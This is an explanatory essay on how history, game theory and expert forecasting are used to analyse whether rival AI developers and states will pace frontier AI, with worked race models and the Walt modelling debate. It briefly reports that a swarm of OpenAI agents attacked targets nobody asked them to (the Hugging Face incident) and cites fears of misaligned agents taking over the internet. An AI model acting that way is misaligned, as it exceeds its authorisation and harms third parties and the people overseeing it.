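# History, Game Theory and Expert Judgement as Methods for Analysing Global Coordination

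## Coordination problems and the methods used to study them

In a coordination problem, each party's best choice depends on what others do, and all could do better by acting jointly than separately. Examples include arms races, climate change and the overfishing of shared seas. To try to work out whether states or firms will manage to act together, historians study past cases closely, game theorists build mathematical models of the parties' incentives, and forecasters draw on the judgement of people who know the field.

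Since the summer of 2026, AI companies and, to a lesser degree, governments have been preoccupied with one question of this kind, which nobody can answer yet: whether rival AI developers, or the United States and China, will slow down together.

### The debate on pacing AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Simon Willison, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They turned to government because they believed each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration",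 as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Some signatories had misgivings, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he considers a planned approach better than a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

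A more detailed proposal followed on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, an episode named after one victim, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In this debate, racing means developing a technology at full speed, and pacing means holding development back so that safety work can keep up. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean a halt. He wants companies to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they can check whether the companies are keeping their commitments. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination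 with authoritarian ones as far as verification allows. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators, without waiting for others to do the same.

*Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same access that weekend, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slower pace. On 29 September, six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a supervising committee of the board. The accord is not legally enforceable, and none of these four measures sets a limit on the speed of AI development.

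Firmer steps came on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’* that Amodei asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones, and that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

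The objections conflict. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's own company is winning. Other critics warn that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is far from enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

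Governments have agreed on much less. At their Washington summit in September, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on both measures, and *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms them. Neither measure slows AI development. Trump wrote on the morning of the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and a Chinese government spokesperson dismissed Amodei's proposal as an unfair attempt to hold back Chinese competition, as WVIA reported in *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

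The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contains this. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI. The meeting came days after the US government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Meanwhile, each government is gathering partners. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, count 29 countries that signed the agreement for a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization and 24 signatories to Pax Silica, the American initiative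 on chip and AI supply chains.

### Three basic games

Game theorists study situations like this by reducing them to small models called games. Three games are very common, and each can involve just two parties who choose either to hold back or to race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Spectators at a concert face this problem when each stands up to see better, because once everyone is standing, nobody has a better view than before. Two states that keep adding missiles face it too, and end up poorer and no safer.

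In a stag hunt, each party prefers to cooperate if the others do, and to look after itself if they don't. A band rehearsal works this way, and so does eradicating a disease, because a country can safely stop vaccinating only once every other country has eliminated the disease too.

In the game of chicken, each party wants the other to give way, and both do worst if neither does. Two drivers who meet on a single-track road face this problem, as did the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

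The games differ only in how a party ranks four outcomes:

| Outcome for one party | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Second | Best | Second |
| It races, the other holds back | Best | Second | Best |
| It holds back, the other races | Worst | Worst | Third |
| Both race | Third | Third | Worst |
| Equilibrium | Both race | Both hold back, or both race | One races, the other holds back |

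An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The bottom row follows from the rows above it, leaving aside equilibria in which players choose at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both parties race, one that holds back alone falls from its third-best outcome to its worst. Both racing is therefore an equilibrium, even though both parties would do better if both held back. Both holding back is not an equilibrium, because either party can move from its second-best outcome to its best by racing. In the stag hunt, racing alone would move a party from its best outcome to its second-best, so both holding back is an equilibrium.

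Strictly, a prisoner's dilemma played once does not meet the definition of a coordination problem, because racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. It becomes one when the parties interact repeatedly and can respond to each other's moves, as states and AI companies normally do.

AI developers are usually said to be in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but the pressure that the letter's signatories describe, not to slow down alone, fits a stag hunt equally well. The two games differ in what a company would do if it were certain that its rivals were holding back, which nobody can determine by watching a race in progress. In a stag hunt, the company would hold back too, so inspection would solve most of the problem, and embedded evaluators are a good start. In a prisoner's dilemma,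 it would try to pull ahead, so evaluators could only document the cheating, and an agreement would also need penalties.

The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's six-week delay fits poorly with the simple prisoner's dilemma, in which no firm slows down on its own. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is not a neutral judge of that, and a firm may also gain as much from a delay as it loses, through a safer product or a better reputation. The case for a stag hunt looks weaker between the United States and China. Amodei wants talks with China alongside continued export controls, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A party that prefers staying ahead to mutual restraint has the preferences of a player in the prisoner's dilemma or chicken.

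### Case studies, formal models and expert judgement

A case study closely examines one event or a few to find out why they turned out as they did. The analyst uses documents, testimony and the sequence of events to explain the outcome, and may also draw a lesson from it. The explanation can be wrong because the record is incomplete or the analyst has misread it. Even when the explanation is right, the lesson can be wrong if the case was unusual.

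Chatham House, the London policy institute, reasons from cases when it argues that rapid progress on governing AI may become politically possible only after a costly failure. It notes that the Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety and that the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger capital requirements for banks. Both crises produced rules, but estimating how often crises do so also requires counting those after which governments did nothing, which are easy to overlook. Leaving them out creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises when whatever brings a case into the sample also influences its outcome. Chatham House concedes that crises have not reliably produced good governance, but it also claims that they frequently produce governance of some kind, which two cases cannot establish.

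A formal model describes players, choices, information and payoffs precisely enough to derive conclusions mathematically. The conclusions depend on the parties being as the model describes them. Other people can find mistakes in the derivation, but the larger danger lies in the assumptions. Swapping the top two rankings in the prisoner's dilemma column above produces the stag hunt column, where mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. This one change in what the parties are assumed to want turns a hopeless situation into a hopeful one, though the mathematics is correct in both cases. Richer models face the same difficulty. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which racing, pacing or either can be the equilibrium, depending on the size of the danger and a few other quantities.

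In expert judgement, an expert uses what they know to answer a question with a forecast, ideally a probability. Most expert judgement the public hears is unaided, which means the expert thought about the situation without following a set procedure. Amodei's September essay contains two examples. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents (agents pursuing aims their makers did not intend) could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He also believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Events will test the first forecast at least roughly. The second is harder to test because it compares two futures, and at most one of them will happen. Experts can also be overconfident or have a stake in the answer, and people with similar inside knowledge can disagree widely, as Sawyer's doubts about pacing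 show.

Researchers can also generate new evidence by paying volunteers to play games in a laboratory or by having people role-play the parties to a conflict. This lets them observe behaviour, though the players are seldom the real decision-makers and the stakes are never those of the real situation.

### Explaining, predicting and designing

An analyst may want to explain a past outcome, predict a future one, or design an agreement that the parties would accept and keep. Arguments about method often go wrong because people confuse these aims.

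Questions about global coordination can concern explanation, prediction or design. Explaining why the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed calls for archival research. Predicting whether the United States and China will sign a limit on AI development before a given date calls for a probability. A forecaster can give probabilities that prove well judged over many such questions with only a hazy idea of the causes. A probability is of little help in deciding how long a waiting period should last or what an embedded evaluator must be able to see, because the drafter needs to know what would change it.

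A method can therefore be good for one purpose and bad for another. A historian may explain convincingly why a negotiation failed and still be no better than anyone else at predicting the next failure. A model may be too crude to predict when two governments will sign an agreement but still be useful to the people drafting it, if it correctly identifies whether they need inspectors or penalties. Chatham House explains what caused past reforms and then predicts what it will take to govern AI. That prediction requires a separate argument that AI resembles reactors and banks in the ways that mattered for those reforms.

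A stag hunt complicates prediction further. Both outcomes are equilibria, so each party's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A respected forecast that nobody will slow down gives every party a reason not to slow down, and may therefore help bring about the outcome it predicts.

### What makes a transformative technology hard to analyse

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change economies or the balance of power so much that earlier experience may be a poor guide. By definition, such a technology has few precedents. Analysts of AI often turn to nuclear weapons because there are so few other cases to compare, and a handful of cases, however well understood, is too few to establish how often states succeed in restraining themselves.

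Nobody has observed the payoffs of the AI race. Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and he extrapolates from it to the catastrophe he fears. Trump, by contrast, calls the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA. With nuclear missiles, both superpowers at least had evidence from test explosions and two destroyed cities. A modeller of the AI race has to assume the payoffs that determine the result, and the parties may disagree about which game they are in.

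The situation also changes while people study it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei noted that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned this summer that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Expert opinion also dates quickly. Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, but he now thinks it is urgent, so a survey that recorded his view in 2023 would be out of date.

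Finally, many of the main actors in AI are private firms, whereas the classic cases and models of arms control concern governments, each of which can commit its whole country. Chatham House observes that corporations increasingly control the computing power and the most advanced models, and their executives joined the leaders for a working lunch at the G7 summit in June. Firms answer to investors and must obey competition law. Two companies that agree to develop their products more slowly may be breaking that law, a risk governments don't face when they agree to build fewer missiles. Amodei has pushed for antitrust waivers for this reason. Altman replied that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before it begins, The Indian Express reported, so the heads of two leading firms disagree about whether the law is an obstacle.

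## Formal models of racing and restraint

Whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what they gain by racing and how dangerous racing is.

### A two-firm race in numbers

Suppose two firms each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both race, each earns 2. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose racing can cause a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. The probability of disaster is p if one firm races, q if both do, and zero if neither does.

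A firm's expected payoff is what it earns without a disaster, multiplied by the probability of avoiding one. If both firms pace, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4(1 − p) and the other gets 1 − p. If both race, each gets 2(1 − q).

| Expected payoff to one firm | p = q = 0.1 | p = q = 0.3 | p = 0.3, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the other paces | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
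| It paces, the other races | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Both race | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Equilibrium | Both race | Both pace, or both race | Both pace |

When racing carries a 10% risk, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, because 3.6 beats 3 if the rival paces and 1.8 beats 0.9 if the rival races. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. At 30%, racing alone yields 2.8 rather than 3, so if both firms are pacing, neither gains by switching to racing. But a firm whose rival is racing still prefers to race, because 1.4 beats 0.7. This is a stag hunt with two equilibria (leaving aside, as before, those in which firms choose at random). In the last column, a second racer raises the risk from 30% to 70%. A firm whose rival is racing now prefers to pace, because 0.7 beats 0.6, and mutual pacing is the only equilibrium.

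In the table, mutual pacing is an equilibrium if 4(1 − p) is no more than 3, that is, if p is at least 25%. Mutual racing is an equilibrium if 2(1 − q) is at least 1 − p. The first condition depends on how dangerous it is to race alone, and the second on how much danger the second racer adds. If p is low and q is high, say 10% and 70%, neither condition holds and the firms are playing chicken.

The second condition implies that if a second racer adds no danger, so that p equals q, mutual racing remains an equilibrium at any risk short of certainty. At a 90% risk, two racing firms get 0.2 each, and a firm that slowed down alone would get 0.1. Convincing both firms that racing is very dangerous gives them a reason to pace together, but it doesn't eliminate mutual racing as an equilibrium. To eliminate it, each firm has to believe that its own restraint would make a disaster less likely even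 if its rival kept racing.

When the danger is greater, a firm needs less trust in its rival to justify pacing. If p and q are both 30%, a firm should pace only if it thinks its rival is at least 78% likely to pace too. If both are 50%, a one-in-three chance is enough.

### A race that continues over time

In a race that lasts for years, firms watch each other and can change speed, which a model with a single choice represents poorly. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model this longer race.

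At every moment, each of two firms picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has already built. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm can speed it up. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at some rate per unit of time, called the hazard, which never falls as the firm's distance above the threshold grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Because the hazard depends on the leader's capability level and not its current speed, a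 leader that has passed the threshold stays in danger during a pause until the threshold catches up.

Pacing in this model means moving along the threshold at speed g. The firms keep improving their products and run no risk, but they give up the extra growth they would get at full speed.

Fudenberg and Koh then compare two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing plan, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along with it. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long to be worthwhile. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up, and the leader decides when, if ever, to stop and wait.

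The result depends on what the two economists call the effective hazard. This is a single number that summarises how costly the danger of a race is to a firm that starts level with its rival on the threshold. They compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one of their illustrations α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. (The unit of time is arbitrary, so these aren't annual risks.)

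Below the lower cutoff, the racing plan is an equilibrium, and firms that respond only to their current positions cannot sustain permanent pacing. The outcome resembles the first column of the table, but the reason is different. The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit that both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms earn more when they both race than when they both pace, so they prefer to race and are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The danger falls on everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits. They note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms took any of society's losses into account.

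Between the cutoffs, both plans are equilibria. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one illustration, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race regardless. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. If it races from the start, it earns 0.3448, about 1.5% more, so it races.

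When the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, the pacing plan is still an equilibrium and the racing plan isn't. This cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races anyway, so above it a leader gains even from a brief spell on the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's theorem rules out an equilibrium in which firms race in all circumstances, but it doesn't prove that every remaining equilibrium involves pacing. Their summary, that only pacing survives, is therefore stronger than the theorem. Even under the pacing plan, a leader that starts far enough above the threshold never stops.

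Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing or at least do not hurt it. Better safety makes a race less dangerous, but it also shrinks the advantage of racing over pacing, and the second effect is larger. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2. But when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety research comes to matching full-speed development.

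### Hidden capabilities

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is. But AI companies keep their newest models private for a while before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, the model is invisible to the rival, earns nothing and creates no danger.

A firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement races alone while its rival continues to pace. By the time the rival finds out and starts to race, the firm has a lead equal to this lag multiplied by 1 − g, and it keeps that lead. If safety moves at half of full speed (g = 0.5), a year of secret racing gives a lead worth six months of full-speed work.

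Pacing fails at any detection lag when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, provided that the hazard never climbs too high, pacing can survive if rivals detect cheating within less than a critical lag, but not otherwise. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, so transparency can make pacing possible but doesn't ensure that firms choose it.

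This strengthens the case for embedded evaluators, such as those from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models. In a continuing race, early detection lets the rival respond, and the prospect of that response is itself a penalty. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress.

The assumption that an AI model creates no danger until it is deployed is doubtful. METR published a report in May 2026 on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If undeployed models are also dangerous, secrecy hides both the cheating and some of the danger, and the firms cannot tell how far above the threshold they are.

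### The folk theorem

The threat to race after a rival cheats is an example of a grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and then never cooperating again. If the two firms play the earlier game every year, without the disaster, each gets 3 a year as long as both pace. A firm that breaks the arrangement gets 4 this year and 2 in every later year, because its rival now races too. Cheating therefore gains the firm 1 this year but loses it 1 in every year afterwards. If a payoff next year is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff this year, pacing holds when δ is at least one half.

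Racing every year is also an equilibrium, since neither firm gains by pacing alone. Taking turns is another equilibrium, with one firm racing in odd years and the other in even years. Each firm then averages 2.5, and the same threat keeps both to the schedule if δ is at least one half.

The folk theorem generalises this. When players repeat a game indefinitely and care enough about the future, almost any achievable set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the example, a firm can guarantee itself 2 by always racing, so any achievable pair of averages qualifies if both are above 2. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it informally before anybody published it. Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a well-known version in 1986.

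This means that players in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain restraint, but it also makes their behaviour hard to forecast. The same firms with the same payoffs may pace forever, race forever, take turns, or pace in most years with occasional bursts of racing. An observer therefore cannot conclude from a race that restraint is impossible, or from restraint that it will last. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the players expect of each other, and those expectations come from history, communication and habit, which the model leaves out.

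Cooperative equilibria can also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh find that, when profits grow fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which two firms take turns at risky development. Both do better than they would by pacing, but the public is less well protected.

One way to recover some predictive power is to prove results that hold in every equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, firms that start level on the threshold race forever in every equilibrium. Under other conditions, they derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date in any equilibrium. Such results are less satisfying than a forecast, but they don't require guessing which equilibrium the firms will choose.

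The requirement that players care about the future may also fail in the case of AI. The weight δ includes the probability that the game will continue. Suppose a firm would value next year's profit at 90% of this year's, but sees only a 50% chance that the race will still be open by then, because someone may have won it. The effective weight is then 0.45, which is too low to sustain the pacing arrangement in the example, even if the firm is wrong about how soon the race will end.

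Concern for the future can also encourage conflict. *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, describes a model by Robert Powell in which states that care more about the future are more willing to fight, because they value the long peace that would follow a victory. A government that expects to win the AI race and enjoy the results for decades might reason the same way.

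### How assumptions drive the conclusions

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). In their model, each team chooses once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the wish to finish first drives safety down. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, added time to the model, so competitors could wait and learn more before using a risky technology. In July 2026, Fudenberg and Koh published a model in which a firm that stopped could never start again. In their September model, a firm can pause and resume, so it gives up much less by pausing.

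Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that knowing more about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Both can be right because their models differ. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, so they can't use information to enforce anything, but they can learn from it that the race is close and that cutting corners might win it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so they can use information to catch a cheat in time to respond. Whether publishing capabilities is wise therefore depends partly on whether developers can still adjust to each other or are in a final sprint.

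*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. This conclusion is more hopeful, even though the paper's assumptions about disaster are more pessimistic. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Their affiliation matters mainly for the choice of assumptions, since anyone can check the mathematics in the appendix.

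The players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each decides once whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. This never happens if the winner paused first, and it happens with a probability of 15% if the winner raced. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, and the improvement is larger when the outcome depends more on capability and less on luck.

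For two equally capable states, with W = 1 and little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time instead of 50%. In this case, if C is below about 1.6, racing is the only equilibrium. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, both mutual racing and mutual pausing are equilibria. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. These are the same three regions as in the two-firm example.

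The crucial step is letting C exceed 1, so that the loss from a disaster can be greater than the gain from winning. Roussel and colleagues point out that Armstrong and his co-authors did not allow this. With that limit, two evenly matched states in this example would always race, and removing it is enough to make a moratorium possible. Fudenberg and Koh are closer to the older view, since their firms can lose all their future profits and nothing more. That may be realistic for a company, but it does not suit a government whose population might die.

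When the two states are unequal, a fourth outcome is possible, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If the frontrunner would win 88% of races on equal terms, then for values of C between roughly 1.4 and 3.6 it pauses regardless, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The laggard races, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. The follower also races in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, but this does no harm because only the leader's capability creates danger in their model. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that a reckless laggard can win and cause the catastrophe itself. Whether the United States should worry about a Chinese developer that is well behind depends a good deal on which assumption is closer to the truth.

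The result is also sensitive to the 15% figure. Roussel and colleagues justify it with surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of this magnitude. But those researchers were estimating the overall risk from AI, while the figure in the model is the additional risk from racing instead of pausing. If that additional risk is 5%, C must be at least 2.9, not 1.6, for a joint pause between evenly matched states to be an equilibrium.

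Other work treats the race as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues mention two such papers from 2025, one by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman and one by Robin Young, and a 2026 report from the research institute RAND that covers both situations in one model. All these authors disagree mainly about how bad a disaster would be, what a lead is worth, and whether anyone will have time to react, rather than about logic.

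### Choosing the players and the payoffs

A modeller has to decide who the players are before specifying their payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh choose two profit-maximising firms and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues choose two states, arguing that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. They concede that a state isn't a single decision-maker. An American president, for instance, also plays an electoral game on a four-year cycle and may make choices that harm the country in the long run.

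Restraint is much harder to sustain with more players. In the example with a 30% risk, a firm needed to be at least 78% confident that its rival would pace. If it has five rivals that decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the arrangement by racing, it needs to be about 95% confident in each. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect a moratorium to be harder with more players.

A model without a government leaves out an obvious solution. In the example with a 10% risk, suppose a regulator could penalise any firm that races. An expected penalty of 0.6 cancels the advantage of racing alone, so mutual pacing becomes an equilibrium. But mutual racing also remains an equilibrium until the penalty exceeds 0.9. A regulator that set the penalty at 0.7 might see no change in behaviour and conclude that penalties don't work, even though the firms would pace if they trusted each other to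 do the same.

Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, objects to the two-player picture. He and his colleagues at Cambridge's Bennett School analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union, NATO and the G20. They found that the bodies were converging on similar priorities, such as data protection and accountability for algorithms, although they prefer different ways of achieving them. The researchers had expected to find rival blocs. Turbov argues that a country or regional body can gain influence by hosting negotiations and setting precedents, even if it builds no leading models.

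The objection that two players are too few is probably right for many questions about AI governance, but it is weaker for the question of whether development will slow down. Agreement on priorities in policy documents doesn't show that any of the bodies that issued them can affect the speed of a leading laboratory. A modeller should include a party if its choices could change the outcome, and should count a bloc as one player only if its members will act together.

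The payoffs are harder to specify, because the result can depend on differences too small to measure. In the two-firm example, mutual pacing is not an equilibrium of a single round when a lone racer's risk is 20%, but it is at 30%. No existing evidence can distinguish between those two levels of risk for advanced AI. Fudenberg and Koh's model requires values for the hazard, the value of a lead, the speed of safety research and the firms' patience. It also assumes that both firms can see where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about that, so two firms that are each sincerely pacing by their own estimates may each think the other is cheating.

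When firms disagree about the danger, one optimist can be enough to make both race. Suppose one firm believes that p and q are both 10% and the other believes they are both 30%. The optimist races whatever its rival does. The pessimist would pace if its rival did, but it knows its rival will race, so it prefers to race too. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective quantity that is the same for both states, and leave differing beliefs to future work. They argue that states increasingly perceive the danger, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. However, signing a declaration is easy, and it doesn't show how much risk of catastrophe a government would accept for a lead over its rival.

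Without measurements, a model can still show the direction of an effect. In both recent papers, restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is greater. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it is also easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller. Such results are more trustworthy when several models with different assumptions agree on them. Policymakers can use them to decide which factors to try to change, but not to calculate how large a change is needed. To study whether people behave as the models predict, researchers have begun having volunteers and language models play race games.

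### Walt's charge and the replies

Doubts about formal modelling are much older than the AI race. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, Walt (1999) accused the formal theorists in his own field, security studies, of being rigorous but having little to say. He found their work precise and consistent, but disappointing in its originality and its fit with the evidence.

Walt argued that many elaborate models lead to conclusions that nobody doubted. He translated one result of Morrow's complex model of crisis bargaining into plain English: states don't begin a crisis when they think the other side has a big advantage. Other models yield surprising conclusions that are hard to believe. In a 1989 book on the balance of power, Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose deduced that a threatened state can save itself by handing resources to the strongest state until that state holds exactly half of the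 total. Walt observed that real states are notoriously reluctant to do this. To make the theory fit European alliances before 1914, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose also had to add a separate assumption that the quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine ruled out a partnership between France and Germany.

Walt also objected to the folk theorem and to multiple equilibria in general. When theorists made their models more realistic, for example by letting players be uncertain about each other, the models allowed several outcomes. Theorists narrowed these down with stricter definitions of rational play, but the prediction could then depend on which definition they picked. Walt noted that two well-known models differed on whether uncertainty was necessary for deterrence to fail, and concluded that "one can create a model to produce any particular conclusion that one might want".

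His most concrete evidence was a count of articles in four leading journals. Between 1989 and 1998, they published 89 articles containing formal models, and he judged that only 35 of these offered systematic evidence. He considered this neglect of testing the most serious limitation of formal work. He didn't want to banish models, and he praised several, including one by James Fearon that clarified how selection effects distort the record of deterrence. But he worried about a field that chose its questions because they suited the mathematics.

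The journal, *International Security*, printed the replies later that year. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow put consistency ahead of Walt's other two standards. They argued that one can derive any conclusion from a theory that contradicts itself, so no evidence could count against it. They gave the example of Powell's model, which exposed a gap in Thomas Schelling's famous verbal argument that two nuclear powers might each attack out of fear that the other was about to. Powell showed that this could happen only if neither side can end the crisis by giving way. If either can, nuclear war occurs only by accident. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow also admitted that an equilibrium they had published with a co-author turned out to be a mathematical error, and took some comfort that explicit assumptions had allowed the mistake to be found. Finally, they cited the forecasting record of a model of Bueno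 de Mesquita's own.

Powell's reply to Walt, *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, compared formalisation to an accounting standard. Good accounts don't make a firm profitable, but they let insiders and outsiders see what is going on. Powell complained that scholars who wrote in ordinary language claimed to derive opposite conclusions from the same basic principles. Some realists held that states try to maximise their relative power, and others that states mainly want to preserve the existing balance. If both conclusions really followed from the same premises, something was wrong, and nobody could find out what without a transparent argument. Powell also thought that a 40% rate of testing proved the opposite of what Walt claimed. Some of the most influential non-formal works contained no systematic tests either.

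That number could not settle the argument, because Walt had not counted how often non-formal articles tested their claims. Powell acknowledged that neither he nor Walt was disinterested, that he had picked his own examples to suit his case, and that no social scientist should accept either assessment on the evidence they had presented.

The other replies conceded less. *All Mortis, No Rigor* (Zagare, 1999) held that formal models offer the strongest protection against bad argument, and faulted Walt for tolerating inconsistency. In *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, Martin (1999), who described herself as a consumer rather than a producer of such theory, examined six journals from 1994 to 1998 and concluded that formal theorists were not about to take over the field. Walt's rejoinder, *A Model Disagreement* (1999), maintained that recent formal work had not produced powerful new explanations,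 but repeated that it had a place alongside other methods.

The AI race models give both sides some support. They reach conflicting results on whether information about rivals is dangerous. Because their assumptions about who moves, when, and with what knowledge are explicit, a reader can trace the conflict to the difference between choosing once and choosing repeatedly. This supports Powell's accounting standard, since the source of the disagreement might have been much harder to find in informal essays. Some results are also less obvious than Walt would have predicted, such as the finding that firms may cooperate by taking turns at dangerous development. But he would be right that none of this establishes which model describes the AI industry.

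Testing may not be able to settle that in the usual way, because nobody has a set of completed AI races to compare with the predictions. The political scientists Clarke and Primo go further and deny that statistical models of data are useful for testing theoretical models, which puts them at odds with both Walt and Powell. They still want theory and evidence to inform each other, but think scholars need a new justification for linking the two. For the AI race, researchers can do a more modest kind of checking by finding out whether developers can detect a rival's progress, how long developers keep new models hidden, and whether a firm that slows down loses its lead.

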